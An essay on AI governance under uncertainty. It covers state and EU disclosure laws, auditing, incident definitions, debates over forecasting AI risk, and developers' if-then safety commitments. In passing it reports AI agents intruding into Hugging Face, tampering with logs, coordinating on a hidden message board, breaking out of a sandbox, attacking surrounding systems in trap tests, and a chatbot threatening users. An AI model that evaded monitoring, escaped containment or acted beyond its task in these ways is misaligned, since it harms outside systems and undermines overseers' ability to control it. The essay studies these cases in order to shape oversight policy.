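A government can adopt these measures without first deciding how dangerous AI is. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent. They recommend 15 process rules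 and institutions. Britain had only one of these in February 2025, the AI Security Institute, which depends on developers agreeing to give it access.

### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of this information. The details for New York come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the state laws.

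| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Separate EU reporting duty | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Outside experts must test very capable models | Developer describes any it used | Developer describes any it used | Annual audit of compliance |
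| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes its approach as "very light-touch". The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than those available to the public.

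This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, so developers only have to consider a version of marginal risk.

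New York and Illinois largely copied California, but Illinois added the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), no other state requires such an audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to criticize the developer.

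The states' fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, and it is trivial for the largest companies. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of annual revenue, which gives them a much stronger reason to answer questions.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report serious dangers. Latham & Watkins' comparison mentions no safe harbour for outside researchers in any of the three states.

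### Europe's first questions

The European Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers when discussion isn't enough.

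The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and it left out some developers because it had recently been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

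The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models. In early November it sent them further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. According to Euronext, officials had said in the summer that both companies briefed them before making the incidents public. These accounts could both be true if the cases the Commission learned of from the press came later.

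The Commission's new questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Good answers would help establish how common such incidents are, provided the companies also disclosed how many times their agents ran without trouble. But even a developer with a legal duty to report can't disclose behaviour it failed to notice.

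### Voluntary access

The US federal government has relied on developers' cooperation. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not enforceable in court. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company.

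An embedded evaluator could see much more than someone who tests a finished model for a few days. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack was over. An evaluator already working there might have noticed the agents' message board while the agents were still using it. But the public would learn little if the company could veto what the evaluator published or end the arrangement after an unfavorable finding.

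Companies have often disclosed little when disclosure was voluntary. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, although other developers could have learned from one.

### Who sets the test

The state laws leave developers to define their own danger thresholds. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous if it doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, and another only if it multiplies their success by ten. If both find a fourfold increase, the first has to report that its model crossed its threshold, while the second can truthfully report that its model did not.

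The Illinois audit won't remove this problem, because the auditor checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. A developer with lax thresholds could pass every year. The audit should still catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run, and the auditor's access to unredacted documents makes misleading summaries riskier for the developer.

The EU can also test a model itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This verification will take staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

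Developers may also avoid looking for evidence of risks. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against the companies in court. A law that requires developers to disclose test results, but not to run tests, would strengthen the incentive not to test.

### Reports that nobody can read

Confidential reports can help a government act, but they can't settle a public dispute. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. If the summaries showed that agents often tried to evade monitoring, officials would know, but the forecasters on FRI's panel wouldn't see the evidence and would keep giving the same probabilities.

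Illinois requires developers to publish their audit reports, but lets them redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Even the state receives a redacted copy. Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* printed before final passage, officials would publish anonymised incident totals each year from 2029. These totals would help forecasters, especially if officials also published the number of runs, and would reveal almost nothing to attackers or competitors.

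Some details should stay secret. For example, a full account of how testers got past a model's biological safeguards would show others how to do it. California sensibly requires a developer that redacts information to describe what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as security allows, and to keep the original for five years. A regulator could then check whether the company had used security as an excuse to hide embarrassing information.

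### What counts as an incident

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much disclosure rules depend on their definitions. It clearly doesn't fit three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a test designed to measure hacking, which might qualify. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test had a different purpose. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that it did.

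If the intrusion qualified, and the reporting period began when OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, the company would have had until August 4 to tell California. The 72-hour limit in the newer state laws would have expired on July 23. Both deadlines fall after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's law applies to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission has so far only asked for information, and Hardwareluxx reported no finding of a breach.

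High reporting thresholds spare officials from handling many trivial reports, but they also exclude most near misses. Researchers need these events most because they are common enough to count and to use in scoring forecasters. A government could require a quick report of any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one was hurt, and reserve full investigations for serious cases.

### The developers' case

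Developers have reasonable objections. Each new state law adds to what Levi and colleagues call a "patchwork", and a company may have to report the same event to several authorities by different deadlines. Qualified auditors will be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may have no auditing experience or may be too close to the companies.

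The burden is probably modest for the largest developers, though. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only small changes to meet most of the Illinois law. Casper and colleagues write that leading developers have already promised to do many of the things their paper recommends. The revenue threshold spares smaller companies the main duties but leaves some risks uncovered. California's legislators acknowledged in the state's law that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

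Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A detailed test report might reveal how a company trained a model, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises without taking notes or making copies. This protects secrets but makes it harder to check an auditor's conclusions later.

Developers may also worry that the information they reveal will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering it. Leading AI companies are pressing the EU for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. These companies understand their models better than anyone, but under such standards they would again choose what to measure.

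### The missing data on jobs

These laws will do little to settle the dispute about young workers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commission listed systemic risks including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, but not unemployment. The states' definition of catastrophic risk also omits unemployment.

Developers could help show whether AI reduces hiring of young people without revealing anything dangerous. The Stanford researchers didn't know when each firm had adopted AI, but developers know when their business customers opened accounts and how heavily they use them. A government could require developers to share these data with its statistical agency, which could match them to employment records and publish results without naming any firm. Researchers could then see whether hiring of young people fell after a firm adopted AI or had already been falling.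 Firms that adopt early may differ from the rest in other ways that affect hiring, so the results would still be less clear than those of a randomised trial.

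## How should governments act before the evidence is in?

Governments can fund studies and demand data from developers, but they will have to make some decisions before the results arrive. Some critics warn against basing costly policies on probabilities that nobody can justify. Others warn that waiting for strong evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

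In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

An insurer can justify the price of a car policy with records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

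A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, but accuracy on near-term questions has not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can hide a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about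 a trillion under the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of chance variation. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. By a rough calculation, about 1,000 such events would be enough under either rule. An AI forecaster could forecast that many. The more serious problem is that none of the 1,000 events would be much like human extinction.

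The uncertainty matters because a small probability of an enormous harm can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Nobody can show which probability is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on open-weight models, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from those models.

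Ezra Karger of FRI defends probability estimates in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He points out that people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and that a stated probability gives others something to challenge. But he concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that officials find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, adds that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a less precise one than a probability.

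This reply works well for ordinary harms. In the invented example, a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion accident. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the annual chance of an accident without it were below 2%. Officials need only good reasons to think the chance is above or below 2%, not an exact probability.

The same approach breaks down for extinction. If a rule with the same cost halved the annual chance of extinction, and the government valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the rule would be worth adopting at any chance above

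$1 billion / (0.5 × 8 billion × $1 million) = 0.00000025

or one in four million a year. No forecaster can tell whether the risk is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is a good enough reason to believe in God.

Governments could use forecasts of smaller harms to justify many safety rules without estimating the risk of extinction. Harford, who is sceptical of extinction estimates, notes that people can observe the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and may learn something about larger risks from such losses. They would learn less than they do about large asteroids from small ones, because nobody knows how the frequency of small AI disasters relates to the frequency of large ones.

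Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

That last condition is so demanding that it excludes the $1 billion rule, which is worthwhile on average but loses money if the less worried experts are right. One reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim is itself a forecast that nobody can score.

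### When does caution become delay?

Casper and colleagues propose process rules that would require developers to document and report what they do. They worry more about governments that wait for evidence, and describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

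The comparison shows that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is abusing the request. Tobacco companies were disputing a large body of evidence about people who had already died, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes is thin. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and a fair test would include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

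Their argument about biased evidence is stronger. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, such as whether a chatbot makes openly racist statements, and may miss subtler prejudice. A record of past harm is also little help in predicting unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. If governments act only on the risks with the most evidence, they will neglect risks that are hard to study, however serious they are.

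Industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people behind a 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard had company ties that the statement didn't disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. In a longer 2025 article, the group listed such interests and acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had misused scientific uncertainty.

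The case for requiring strong evidence before regulating is best when a rule is expensive and hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues criticise a call for this standard, but the call applies it only to "highly committal policy", and they accept that thin evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may do. The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. California's recent decisions fit this common ground. The governor vetoed the stricter bill, saying AI rules needed a basis in evidence and science, but the state later passed its transparency law.

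Some opponents of regulation, including Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, have argued that governments should wait to make new AI rules until they understand marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to the baseline. Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, because a rule about AI can't remove danger that would exist without AI. In GovAI's bioterrorism model, for example, safeguards on AI can remove at most the added risk.

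But marginal risk is a poor reason to postpone every rule. Even the trial with 153 novices couldn't rule out a doubling of their success rate. Officials could also miss a growing risk if they compare each new model only with the previous one. Five models that each add 20% would together multiply the risk by about 2.5, even though none of them would look alarming.

### What waiting costs

The $1 billion rule can show when it pays to wait. On the earlier figures, adopting it is worth an average of $375 million a year, and following a study that is right 80% of the time is worth $525 million. Suppose the study takes a year. A government that waits for it loses $375 million and then gains an extra $150 million a year, so it needs

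$375 million / $150 million = 2.5 years

after the study ends to break even.

A government can also adopt the rule immediately and withdraw it if the study is reassuring. The table leaves out the cost of the study and any cost of withdrawing the rule.

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule, no study | $375 million | $375 million | $1.875 billion |
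| Wait a year, then follow the study | 0 | $525 million | $2.1 billion |
| Adopt the rule, then follow the study | $375 million | $525 million | $2.475 billion |

If withdrawing the rule is free, acting while studying is always $375 million better than waiting. The study has an even chance of being reassuring, so a withdrawal cost of $750 million would cancel that advantage. If the government could never withdraw the rule, it would have only the options in the first two rows, and waiting would be better over any period longer than three and a half years.

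How easily a government can reverse a rule therefore matters as much as the probabilities. A reporting duty is easy to repeal, but a ban that drives researchers and data centres abroad may do damage that repeal can't undo. Even a rule that is easy to repeal may outlast the case for it, because officials and compliance firms come to depend on it. An expiry date would help, since the rule would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

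Harm can also be irreversible. Suppose the accident would do $20 billion of damage every year for 25 years, or $500 billion in total. The rule would pay for itself at any annual chance above 0.4%. The two camps of experts put the chance at 0.5% and 5%, so the study couldn't change the decision and waiting for it would only cost money.

Some decisions are harder to reverse than their alternatives. If a government lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. If it forbids publication, it can lift the ban a year later, although users will have lost a year of benefits. This is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before publication, but not to forbid publication indefinitely.

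The speed of AI progress weakens the case for waiting. In the example, if the study went out of date within two years, the government would never recover the cost of waiting a year for it. Waiting is more attractive if the study is faster. With a 14-week study, like the proposed standing trial, waiting would cost about $100 million, which the government would recover in eight months.

But acting early can interfere with the research. If a rule keeps a model off the market, nobody can observe how people use it. Rules that require testing and reporting avoid this problem because they produce evidence.

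### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears. It needs a trigger (usually something an AI model might become able to do), a test to find out whether the model can do it, and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

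People who disagree about probabilities can support the same commitment. Suppose two experts agree that if AI models become able to carry out a certain kind of attack, $10 billion of defences would prevent $30 billion of damage (the figures are invented). One expert thinks there is a 2% chance that such models will appear within five years, and the other thinks there is a 40% chance.

| Expected net benefit | Expert who says 2% | Expert who says 40% |
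|---|---|---|
| Build the defences now | −$9.4 billion | +$2 billion |
| Promise to build them if such models appear | +$0.4 billion | +$8 billion |

They disagree about building the defences now, but both favour the promise. The sceptic expects that it will probably never cost anything.

The agreement assumes that the experts agree about what the models would do, that the test is reliable, and that there is time to build the defences after the trigger. The first assumption failed in FRI's 2023 collaboration, where the two sides' forecasts of catastrophe would have stayed far apart even if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities in question. The two sides would probably have wanted very different responses. If-then commitments work much better when people disagree about whether a capability will arrive than when they disagree about how dangerous it would be.

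### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic built its safety policy around if-then commitments in September 2023. For instance, if a model became able to give substantial help with biological weapons, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

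Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results when it replaced the policy in February 2026. The commitments had led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, which it began using in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and several governments later required developers to publish such frameworks.

The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. In unclear cases the company applied the stronger safeguards, but it found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

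The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model because of catastrophic risk only if it clearly leads its competitors or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI develops.

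That is a serious argument, but it leaves little of the original promise to pause, because neither situation applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. A company can't credibly promise to stop at a threshold if it can rewrite the promise as the threshold approaches.

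Anthropic had already loosened the policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance and lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stronger safeguards, it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are convincing. A fixed test, for example, can go out of date. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is learning from experience or making its promises easier to keep.

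### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra meets "Critical", its highest threshold for hacking. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

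OpenAI therefore responded before it had proof. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened safeguards, and paused some training after the Hugging Face intrusion. Further tests supported this caution, as Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical on September 1 and released it two days later.

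The commitment changed what OpenAI did, and the change had some downside for the company. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number that outsiders could check. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, so about one in twelve got past the model, though OpenAI has other layers of protection. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it was assessing Astra, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

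The choice of test can determine whether a model looks safe. OpenAI set traps to see whether models running without safeguards would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's tests for unrequested supply-chain attacks, a pre-release version of Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be accurate, because the tests measured different behaviour. A developer that chooses its own tests could therefore satisfy its commitment without discovering the problem AISI found.

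OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had since paused some training and was withholding another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So a company can keep a costly commitment even when competitors might overtake it, although its managers could still decide otherwise next time.

### Writing the triggers into law

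On December 1, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers share common capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, but leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

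A government could solve the enforcement problem by making the same commitment binding on every developer within its jurisdiction. It would need an outside body to choose and run the tests, because existing laws mostly let developers define their own thresholds. Foreign developers would still be a problem, as with any national rule.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a model has crossed the threshold. They are worth adopting once the chance that it has crossed exceeds 10%, so waiting for proof would be a mistake. The law could require safeguards unless the developer shows that the chance is lower. Officials would still have to judge a probability, but it is a much better basis for policy than the probability of extinction because they can test the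 model.

The right trigger for government action depends on whether the harm is reversible. A government can wait for job losses to occur, because help would still arrive in time. It could promise to extend unemployment benefits and pay for retraining if unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 exceeded 15%, whatever the cause. For an engineered epidemic, the trigger has to be a capability that testers can detect before anyone uses it. The government must also prepare its response in advance, since testers may discover the capability only weeks before a developer plans to release the model.
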